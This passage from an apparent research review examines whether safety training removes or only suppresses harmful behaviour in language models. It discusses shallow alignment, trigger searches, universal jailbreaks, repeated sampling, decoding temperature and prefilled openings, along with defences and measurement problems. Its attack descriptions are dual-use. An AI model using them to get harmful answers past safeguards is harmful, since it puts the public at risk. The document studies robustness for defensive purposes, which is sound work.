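The factor is above zero for any finite *D*. Suppose that a starting model answers 69% of harmful requests harmfully, that every harmful answer scores 12 points below every harmless one, and that λ is 1.5. The odds of a harmful answer start at 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2 to 1. Training multiplies them by exp(−8), or about 1/3,000, which lowers the probability of a harmful answer to about 1 in 1,340. The trained model would have about a 78% chance of giving no harmful answers on a test of 330 harmful requests. An adversary who kept asking would need about 1,340 attempts on average to get a harmful answer, up from one or two before training.

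If all harmful answers earn the same low reward, training shrinks their probabilities by the same factor, so the harmful answers that still appear follow the same distribution as before training.

The formula also counts against the claim that training makes bad answers easier to elicit than before. If the reward scores bad answers at least *D* below good ones on every prompt, the odds of a bad answer fall on every prompt, so no prompt can work better on the trained model than it did before training. In the example, an adversary who wants even odds of a bad answer must find a prompt that would have given odds of 3,000 to 1 in favour of one before training. The mixture theorem of Wolf and colleagues allows for training that makes prompts more powerful, but ideal reward training of this kind cannot have that effect.

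Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, because developers train on a sample of prompts and their reward models make mistakes, especially on strange text. On a prompt unlike anything in the sample, the network does whatever its training on other prompts happens to produce. If suppression helps adversaries who work through prompts, the effect must come from this difference between the ideal solution and the real one.

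### How deep the cover goes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the gap is large. They attribute much of it to what they call shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the assistant version of Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then forced the base models to begin their answers with a refusal, and GPT-4 judged whether the completed answers were harmful.

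| Model and forced opening | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no forced opening | 68.6% harmful | 85.4% harmful |
| Base model, "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Base model, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Safety-trained model, no forced opening | 0% | 2.1% |

A base model that starts to refuse usually keeps refusing, because refusals continue that way in ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore produce nearly all of its visible effect by making a few opening words more likely.

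To test whether real models take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models on text that the safety-trained models almost never produce by themselves. They had a compromised version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests. Then they fed each answer, one word at a time, to a safety-trained model and its base model, and measured at every position how far their predictions for the next word diverged. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few words than later on. Several words into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicts much the same continuation as the base model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the same pattern.

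The penalised-reward formula doesn't predict shallow alignment, which is a failure to reach the optimum. Suppose a harmful answer is already under way, and the starting model would carry on 99 times in 100 and back out once. If backing out earns the same reward as an immediate refusal, the optimum multiplies the odds of carrying on by exp(−8), as before, so the model should back out about 97% of the time.

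Qi and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training on answers that open harmfully. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. Both terms of the objective are averages over these answers, so if a harmful opening turns up once in 1,340 answers, whatever follows it makes up about a 1,340th of the average, and training does almost nothing to correct it.

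These measurements support the persistence claim, and they suggest that recovering the bad behaviour will take little effort for anyone who can get past the opening of the answer. They don't support the easier-than-before claim. Deep in a harmful answer, the trained model behaves much like the base model, so the adversary recovers roughly what was available from the base model. Plain requests, meanwhile, produced far fewer harmful answers, with the rate falling from 68.6% to zero for Llama. The assistant versions, unlike the base models, had also learned to follow instructions, but that should have made them more compliant, so it can't explain the fall.

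Fine-tuning usually produces shallow suppression, but developers can make it extend deeper into an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on artificial answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. This increased the model's divergence from the base model at later positions and made it more resistant to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a staged version across three models, measuring how strongly each method suppresses the successive words of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 with ordinary training to 9.0 with staged training on the paper's scale, and the staged models resisted prefilling better.

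The word "shallow" can also mislead, because it describes what a model writes and may not describe the model's internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal state at that marker. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly the state distinguished harmful text from harmless text. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even though its internal state clearly indicates that the answer is harmful. After the first few words, that signal seems to be disconnected from the choice of the next word.

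### When a trigger is hard to find

The best evidence that suppression makes bad behaviour harder to elicit comes from adversaries with far more access to the model than an ordinary user has. They can run automated searches for adversarial triggers, which are strings, often gibberish, that make a model comply when appended to a harmful request. These searches use the model's weights to work out which changes to the string make compliance more likely, so the number of search steps is a natural measure of how hard the behaviour is to elicit.

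Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, ran such searches against open models that had learned to refuse in different ways. Some had learned through preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Others had learned only through supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers. The researchers counted how many more of 25 harmful requests each model answered harmfully when the trigger was added.

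Triggers found after 100 search steps did not raise the rate of harmful answers from two preference-optimised models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B β, but raised it by 40 percentage points or more for models aligned by fine-tuning. Longer searches did not always help. The researchers ran three searches of up to 24 hours each against Llama 2 13B Chat, and the resulting triggers raised the rate by an average of 4 points, with two of the three producing no harmful answers. Triggers found on the three groups of models used in an earlier, much-cited attack had almost no effect on any of the six preference-optimised models in the study.

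The researchers made one of the fine-tuned models by training the Llama 2 7B base model on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which resists triggers. On ordinary safety tests this imitation looked almost as safe as the preference-optimised models, and its average rate of harmful answers was lower than Starling's. Yet it was among the models that gave way within 100 steps. Two models can refuse plain requests about equally often and still differ enormously in how hard they are to break, so a refusal rate is not a reliable measure of that difficulty.

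The study's only controlled comparison counts against the idea that preference optimisation itself made the models resistant. Meade and colleagues trained a small 1.3-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same data, once by fine-tuning and once by direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The two versions broke equally fast. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference optimisation to work properly. Several of the resistant models had also gone through extensive human testing and repair, which may account for much of their resistance.

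The study compares training methods but includes no model from before safety training, so it can't show directly whether suppression made bad behaviour easier or harder to elicit. Its measure, the increase in harmful answers that a trigger produces, would also suit that comparison poorly. A base model that already answers 68.6% of plain requests harmfully, as Llama 2 7B did in Qi and colleagues' test, can gain at most 31.4 points from any trigger, so it would look robust only because it was already harmful. A fairer test would fix a target and count the steps needed to reach it. If the target is harmful answers to half of all requests, the Llama 2 7B base model needs no trigger, while its chat version showed no change after 100 steps. The two figures come from different sets of requests and different judges, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. For this adversary and this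 target, suppression made the behaviour harder to reach.

Meade and colleagues are careful to add that triggers for the resistant models may well exist, and a better search might find them.

### Expert hours, training and filters

Commercial systems add defences around the model, so the difficulty of attacking one depends on more than the model's training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers the institute's search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. The institute's expert testers found one for every system they examined. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time they needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The 10-minute attack was already public, but the testers had to invent the later one.

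In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

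| Target of the universal jailbreak | Expert time |
|---|---|
| Leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harms | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours |

Testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, had similar results. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

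Expert hours are a rough measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. They count the work of the first adversary to find a jailbreak, which others can then copy until the company blocks it. They also depend on the tools available. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make expert time a poor guide to difficulty. Some testers now estimate what an attack costs in dollars instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300.

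All of these figures describe whole systems. The institute attributes the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours to better safety training, monitoring models that screen conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Davies likewise credits separate classifiers and extra training, and neither source reports how much each measure contributed. The contrast between 5 hours and 10 minutes on a single model doesn't separate the effects of training and filters either, because a company can aim both at biology.

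Greater capability seems to have contributed little to robustness, accounting for under 10% of the variation in data from a public attack competition. The data also did not show that more capable models were easier to break overall, though one might expect this if their skill at following strange instructions were the main weakness.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes closer to separating the layers of safeguards, because it covers versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the model, which OpenAI released in November 2026, for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. With the external biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, still without the classifiers.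 Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

In the early version, the external layers accounted for almost all the blocking of these requests, which nobody could have discovered by testing only the finished product. The updated version shows that the model's own refusals can block them too. But these were test requests, and a refusal rate is a poor guide to how many hours a determined attacker would need. To measure how much each kind of safeguard adds to that time, the same experts would have to attack three versions: one with all its safeguards, one with only its own refusals, and one with neither. SecureBio also had access to a version with neither, so the experiment is feasible.

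Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is a cruder test. An adversary who holds the weights can disable any filter, and the institute finds that basic techniques remove trained-in refusals with little effort. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure reflects both the loss of the filters and the adversary's ability to undo the training, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of filters alone.

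The institute's best jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so the dangerous knowledge has survived, consistent with the persistence claim. But a model with no safeguards gives such answers to anyone who asks, so even the system that took 10 minutes to jailbreak was harder to exploit than an undefended one. The view that bad behaviour becomes harder to reach is therefore right about these systems as a whole, though how much of the added difficulty comes from training is unknown.

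### Good behaviour survives suppression too

Safe behaviour may also persist after training suppresses it, so the persistence of bad behaviour need not mean there is anything special about it, such as a hidden opposite behind the good character. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become less safe after training for another purpose. They argue that the later training had masked the models' safe behaviour without removing it.

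Their main examples were two small models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers first tried three defences that add text to the prompt without changing the weights. Depending on the defence, the larger model's rate of harmful answers fell from 29% to between 1% and 21% on one set of harmful requests, and from 33% to between 17% and 27% on another. Its accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 88% to between 75% and 81%, which suggested to the researchers that reasoning and refusing compete.

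They tested this by disabling the components of the network that scored as important for reasoning but not for safe answers. Both models became clearly safer. Disabling a random 20% of components made no difference to safety, so general damage is unlikely to explain the improvement.

One weakness of this evidence is that the models may never have had a safety mechanism to preserve. Li and colleagues class these DeepSeek models among those whose training did not start from a safety-aligned model. The refusals may come from ordinary text, from which Qi and colleagues found that base models learn how to continue a refusal. A prompt that asks for caution might also produce caution in a model that had never been trained to refuse. And since the researchers deliberately spared the components that mattered for safe answers, some shift towards safe answers was to be expected. The experiments do show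 that a capacity for refusing, wherever it came from, survived the reasoning training and returned without new training in refusal.

This weakens one argument for the Waluigi effect. If later training can mask good behaviour as well as bad, masked behaviour probably persists because fine-tuning in general changes how readily a network uses an ability more easily than it erases the ability. We would then expect bad behaviour to survive safety training even without a concealed villain, so its survival is not special evidence for one.

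### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about the attacks that researchers have tried.

| Test | If training is a thin cover | If training raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling and changed decoding | Bad answers appear after an affordable number of draws | The number of draws needed becomes impractical |
| Prefilled answers | Harmful answers approach the base model's rate | The model often backs out partway through |
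| Contextual cues | The behaviour returns at about its old rate in situations that training missed | Broader training closes most of the gaps |
| Internal markers | The network separated good from bad about as well before safety training | Manipulating the marker achieves little, or spoils the output |
| Fine-tuning attacks | A few examples are enough, mainly because they change the opening words | Better safety training increases the number of examples needed |
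| Unlearning and relearning | The model relearns much faster than one that never had the ability | The relearning advantage shrinks as the training improves |

A model can fit the left-hand column on some tests and the right-hand column on others. For example, a company might train a model that doesn't produce bad outputs in response to any prompt anyone has tried, but does after an hour of fine-tuning.

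Both views rule out a suppressed model giving harmful answers more often than its earlier version did under the same attack. If a prefilled opening produced harmful answers 60% of the time before safety training and 90% of the time after it, with instruction tuning held equal, both views would be wrong about that attack, and the claim that suppression makes bad behaviour easier to reach would be right.

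## What repeated sampling and decoding settings bring out of the tail

The simplest attack on a safety-trained model is to keep sending a request that it refuses. An adversary who controls the sampling can also change the decoding settings. Neither method changes the weights or disguises the request, so any harmful answer that appears was already in the model's tail. Repeated sampling therefore directly tests the persistence claim.

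### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose each answer to a request is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *N* answers include at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each answer has a probability *p* of 0.0001 of being harmful, an adversary who samples 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful one. If *p* is a thousand times smaller, the same 10,000 answers give a chance of about 0.1%, and the adversary needs 10 million to get back to 63%. The first harmful answer takes 1/*p* draws on average, so the number of draws grows in proportion to the answer's rarity. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the length of the prompt an adversary needs grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Rarity is therefore a much better defence against repeated sampling than against long adversarial prompts.

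The formula assumes that the adversary needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all *N* attempts succeed, which has probability *p*^*N*. When *p* is one half, ten attempts produce at least one success 99.9% of the time and ten successes 0.1% of the time. The stricter criterion suits an adversary who wants a model that misbehaves every time it is asked.

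Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) use the first formula in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* to argue that safety tuning "typically suppresses rather than eliminates unsafe behaviors". They tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 16 answers per request, 9% of the requests drew at least one unsafe answer. That share rose to 18% with 64 answers and 73% with 1,024.

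If *p* were the same for every request, the 9% would imply about 31% at 64 answers and nearly 100% at 1,024. The actual rate rose more slowly because some requests are much harder than others, and the easy ones tend to succeed early. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation by letting *p* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. In that model, the share of requests that have produced no bad output after *N* draws eventually shrinks in proportion to *N*^−α, where α is small if many requests have a *p* near zero. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many draws reduce that share only tenfold.

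An adversary with a copy of the model can use less computation for repeated sampling. Hajra and colleagues generated many short openings, dropped duplicates, and finished only the rest. This came close to the success rate of 1,024 full answers with 8% to 29% of the computation. But this three- to twelvefold reduction is small compared with the differences in *p* between requests, which can be many orders of magnitude.

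### Ten thousand answers to each request

The largest test of this kind is *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five safety-trained open-weight models. For each request they took one greedy answer, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

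| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of answers, but the share of broken requests also rose steadily as the researchers drew more answers at the same temperature. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 draws per request, and to more after that. We would expect this if Qwen's risk were concentrated in a few requests and Llama's were spread thinly over many. A test with one answer per request would not have shown this difference.

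These results support the persistence claim, because a model that had lost the ability to write such answers would not produce them on a plain request, however often it was asked. Testing the strict version of the claim requires a comparison with a model that never learned the behaviour. Even that model might give bad answers to some of the requests, since several are for insults or prejudice, which any fluent writer can supply.

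Whether the behaviour is also easy to recover depends on the request. Anyone who runs a small model on their own machine can generate ten thousand short answers, but for more than four-fifths of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, that many answers did not include the behaviour.

### Measuring what almost never happens

To measure a probability of one in a million by plain sampling, a tester needs several million answers to a single request. Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They drew answers from a second model *q* that misbehaves more often, and corrected for the difference:

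*P*(harm) = average over answers *y* from *q* of [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of the answer under the original model, *q*(*y*) is its probability under the second model, and *h*(*y*) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the second model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of them is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If we had sampled 500 answers directly from the original model, probably none would have been harmful.

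The second model has to resemble the first, or the weights on the answers vary so much that a few answers dominate the estimate. The researchers made the second model by weakening a pattern in the original's activations that is associated with refusing (discussed in a later section). They could also blend its predictions with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

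Importance sampling doesn't make an attack easier for an ordinary user, because it requires the model's weights. Someone who has the weights and can build the misbehaving second model has no reason to keep sampling the original. The method mainly helps developers check for failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests.

Angell and colleagues also found that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each request that weren't designed to trick a model. Grok-3 refused to reword four of the 313 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An adversary would need nearly 8 million draws on average with the original wording, but fewer than four with the worst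 rewording. For a request about belittling people, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate as low as 5 in a trillion is far too small to check by plain sampling, but the researchers did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers in fewer draws.

An adversary can choose the wording, so how hard it is to get a harmful answer depends on the most effective wording they can find. A few tries at each of 25 wordings may be more likely to produce a harmful answer than a million tries at one.

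### False alarms

A serious objection to all these figures is that the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. By the same formula as before, 10,000 draws per request would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests, a result much like the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example of how large the error can be. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 50 requests and first checked them for standard refusal phrases. Every request had at least one answer without such a phrase, which gave a success rate of 100%. When they inspected the answers by hand, the rate fell to about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

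Language-model judges do better, but nobody has shown that they are accurate enough for the far tail. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four of them in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, using the majority verdict as the standard. Depending on the judge, between 76.8% and 96.7% of the answers it flagged were harmful. But these answers came from models that complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Where only one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that flags 1% of harmless answers raises about a hundred false alarms for every harmful answer.

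Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge error could distort their estimates, but their table limits how common false alarms can be. Even if every flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, a judge that erred equally often on every request would be wrong about only one in 50,000 of that model's answers. For false alarms to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, the judge would have to be wrong about seven times as often on Llama's answers. That is possible, since the two models may word their refusals differently, but it can't explain a rewording that draws flagged answers 28% of the time unless the judge consistently misreads a common type of reply. With fairly little work, a person could read one or two flagged answers for each request, a few hundred in all, and throw out the requests where the judge was wrong. The judge can also miss harmful answers, which would make the true figures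 higher.

### The missing test before safety training

Angell and colleagues didn't test the same models before safety training, so their results can't show that suppression made harmful answers easier to get. The limited evidence from models without safety training suggests that it made them harder to get. In Qi and colleagues' test, the Llama 2 7B base model answered most harmful requests harmfully on the first attempt. If the base versions of Angell and colleagues' five models behave similarly, safety training raised the typical number of draws needed for a harmful answer from one or two to hundreds or thousands.

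Repeated sampling is unlikely to support the claim that suppression makes bad outputs easier to elicit than before. Suppression by definition lowers the probability of the behaviour, and the expected number of samples needed to elicit it is one divided by that probability. On any request where suppression worked, an adversary who relies on repeated sampling therefore needs more samples. The claim could hold for this adversary only on requests or wordings where the training accidentally made harmful answers more likely. A handful of examples can't rule this out, because the probability of a harmful answer is sensitive to wording.

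*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same repeated attack before and after further safety training. The attack makes small random changes to the request at each attempt and stops at the first success. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama 2 7B before the paper's own training method was applied and 14% afterward. For Gemma 2 2B, the success rate fell from 82% to 12%. Two rival methods reduced the success rate on Llama to 58% and 22%. With the method that reduced it to 58%, the rate barely changed between 4,800 and 7,200 attempts, so the attack could not succeed on the remaining requests with anything near that many attempts.

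Hajra and colleagues found that unsafe answers brought up by sampling make good training material. After they trained a model further on such answers, attacks on it succeeded 24% of the time if the answers came from their own varied search, and 36% if they came from ordinary sampling. In these experiments, more suppression made the behaviour harder to elicit, at least for an adversary who relies on repetition.

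### What temperature changes

The decoder divides the model's scores by the temperature *T* before applying the softmax, which raises the odds between any two words at temperature 1 to the power 1/*T*. If the odds of a complying word against a refusing word at the start of an answer are 1 to 10,000 at temperature 1, they become 1 to 100 at temperature 2, and the adversary needs about a hundredth as many draws. At temperature 0.5 they become 1 to 100 million.

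When a model makes a single choice between two words, a high temperature can shrink the effect of safety training, but the trained model still complies less often than the original did at the same temperature. If training divides the odds of complying by 3,000 at temperature 1, it divides them by about 55 at temperature 2.

High temperatures also spoil the text. Suppose that at temperature 1 there is one sensible next word and 50,000 senseless ones, each 100 million times less likely. Together, the senseless words are 2,000 times less likely than the sensible one. At temperature 2, each is only 10,000 times less likely, so together they are five times as likely as the sensible one, and the answer soon turns to gibberish. People who sample at high temperatures therefore usually add a truncation rule. Better truncation rules keep the text coherent at higher temperatures, which has made those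 temperatures more useful to both writers and adversaries.

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that varying the decoding settings was enough to make aligned open models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Later work has tried to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts, since an adversary who tries many settings also draws many answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that temperature changed how successes were distributed across requests, but hardly changed the average success of a single attempt except at the highest values.

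This distinction explains why studies seem to disagree about temperature. Suppose a model always answers one in ten requests harmfully and always answers the rest safely. Its average rate of harmful answers is 10%, and 64 attempts at each request still produce harmful answers to only one in ten. If a higher temperature gave every request a 10% chance of a harmful answer, the average would be the same, but 64 attempts would produce at least one harmful answer to nearly every request. Hajra and colleagues measured the share of requests for which any of 64 answers was unsafe, and for Qwen2.5-7B this share rose steadily with temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that higher temperatures made models less consistent about whether they refused a given prompt, but did not steadily raise the overall rate of compliance. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on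 the model, got a refusal on some runs and an answer on others. Even with greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time, 5% to 12% of prompts got such mixed results.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took the prompts that each of seven open-weight models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten new answers to each at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the new answers were still coherent refusals, but 14.5% to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. If every answer had had the same 8.1% chance of not being a coherent refusal, 57% of prompts would have had at least one such answer in ten. The observed figures are lower partly because they exclude gibberish, which the 8.1% includes, and probably also because the non-refusals were concentrated on borderline prompts. Some of the refused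 prompts were harmless, so answering them was not a safety failure.

Safety training aimed at reasoning models doesn't remove the effect either. Chen and colleagues trained models to decide, before reasoning, whether to refuse, which greatly reduced harmful answers at ordinary settings. Attacks on the trained models still succeeded more often as the temperature rose, with a marked increase at temperatures above 0.8 on the harder of two test sets.

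Howard and colleagues' defence changes the decoder without changing the model. The decoder first generates the opening of an answer greedily. If the opening matches a known way of refusing, the decoder finishes the answer greedily. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples at the high temperature as usual. This raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%, and the share of prompts with at least one lapse in ten answers fell to between 1.5% and 12%. Ordinary answers took only 2% to 4% longer.

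If the program recognises the model's greedy response as a refusal, it returns that refusal every time, so repeating the request doesn't help. The harmful answers are still in the model's tail, but the decoder no longer samples from it. The defence does nothing for requests that the model answers under greedy decoding. An adversary can also still look for a wording that the model doesn't refuse, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the defence out.

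### The worst of many queries

A popular model receives far more queries than any developer can test, and the developer may care most about the worst of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst would be from a small sample. For each query they measured *p*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score:

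ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect the score of the worst query in *n* to rise linearly with ln *n* once *n* is large. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extended it. On this line, −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of one in 100 for 10,000 queries and one in 10 for 100,000. A developer who got no harmful answers from 1,000 test queries would still have good reason to worry about launching to a larger public.

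Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but a minority of very bad misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to the whole sample, had an average error of about 250 times. It also underestimated the risk more often, in 72% of cases compared with 34%.

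Most of these forecasts used a proxy for harm, such as the probability that the model writes one particular sentence. This is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale word. In three cases out of four, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The queries in both tests came from a fixed source, whereas a real adversary learns from failures and changes approach.

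The main experiment included two Claude models and their base models. Comparing each model with its base would come close to testing whether training made bad outputs easier to elicit than before, although the base models also lacked instruction tuning. But the headline figures pool all four models and measure forecast accuracy, not how many samples each model needed to produce a bad output.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study the tail over prompts more directly. Their method, RARETRAP, requires only sending prompts and reading replies. It generates random prompts by a fixed recipe, keeps the tenth that produced the most extreme replies, makes small changes to those, and repeats. Each round reaches about the worst tenth of the round before, so the small probability of the final event can be estimated by multiplying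 larger fractions that are easier to measure. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, three rounds at one in ten and a last step at about one in three gave an estimate of 3.35 in 10,000, using 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found the event about once.

The event measured was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. RARETRAP has so far studied only overlong and repetitive replies, which waste computing power but are not what safety training mainly tries to suppress. The study is still relevant to harmful answers because it shows how much an estimated probability can depend on the choice of prompts. The recipe for its random prompts uses a second language model's vocabulary, and replacing that model changed some estimates more than fiftyfold. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, wrote overlong replies to 55% of prompts under one recipe and 0.9% under another. Eshra and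 colleagues conclude that such a figure describes a model together with a source of prompts, and they don't offer theirs as estimates of what happens in ordinary use. Comparing a model's rare outputs before and after safety training would therefore require drawing prompts from the same source both times.

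## What happens when the adversary writes the start of the answer

Repeated sampling is slow because the adversary has to wait for the model to begin an answer in a way that training made unlikely. Prefilling removes the wait because the adversary writes the beginning. The request is still in plain language, and the weights are unchanged.

### What a fixed opening does to the odds

Divide an answer to a request *x* into an opening *o* and a remainder *r*. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

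*P*(*o*, *r* | *x*) = *P*(*o* | *x*) × *P*(*r* | *x*, *o*)

Suppose safety training has cut the chance that the model starts its answer with a certain compliant opening to 1 in 10,000, and that after this opening it writes something harmful 90% of the time. An adversary who can only sample answers needs about 11,000 on average to get a harmful one that starts this way. If the adversary can prefill the answer with the opening, the model no longer has to produce it, and 90% of the answers are harmful.

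The model's continuation has the same distribution whether the model sampled the opening or the adversary supplied it. Prefilling a short opening therefore gives the adversary faster access to answers that repeated sampling could also have produced. But a longer opening may have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, in which case the adversary could not realistically reach what follows it by sampling.

If safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found, it makes a harmful opening less likely but barely changes how likely the model is to continue harmfully after one. Prefilling a harmful opening then cancels nearly all of the training's effect, leaving a harmful answer about as likely as it would be from the base model with the same opening. The adversary does better than that only if training has made the model more likely to continue harmfully after such an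 opening.

An assistant could be more likely than its base model to continue a harmful answer that the adversary has started. The base model may drift into an imaginary forum thread or reverse its position partway through, whereas instruction tuning teaches an assistant to finish the answers it starts. Suppression may also teach it that refusals come at the beginning of an answer or not at all, which would make a compliant opening stronger evidence than before that the rest will comply. Only this second effect comes from suppression, and neither can add much where the base model already continues the harmful answer 90% of the time.

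### Fifty open-weight models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the largest test so far, run at FAR.AI. The researchers gave 50 open-weight models 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared five openings of each of 23 kinds, without searching for weaknesses in the model under attack. An attack on a request counted as a success only if two judge models both rated an answer as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose. The judges received the request and the model's continuation but not the opening, so the adversary's words couldn't count as harm.

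An adversary who tries 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, makes 115 attempts per request. The results on repeated sampling show that 115 attempts can elicit a good deal of bad output through repetition alone, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill as a control.

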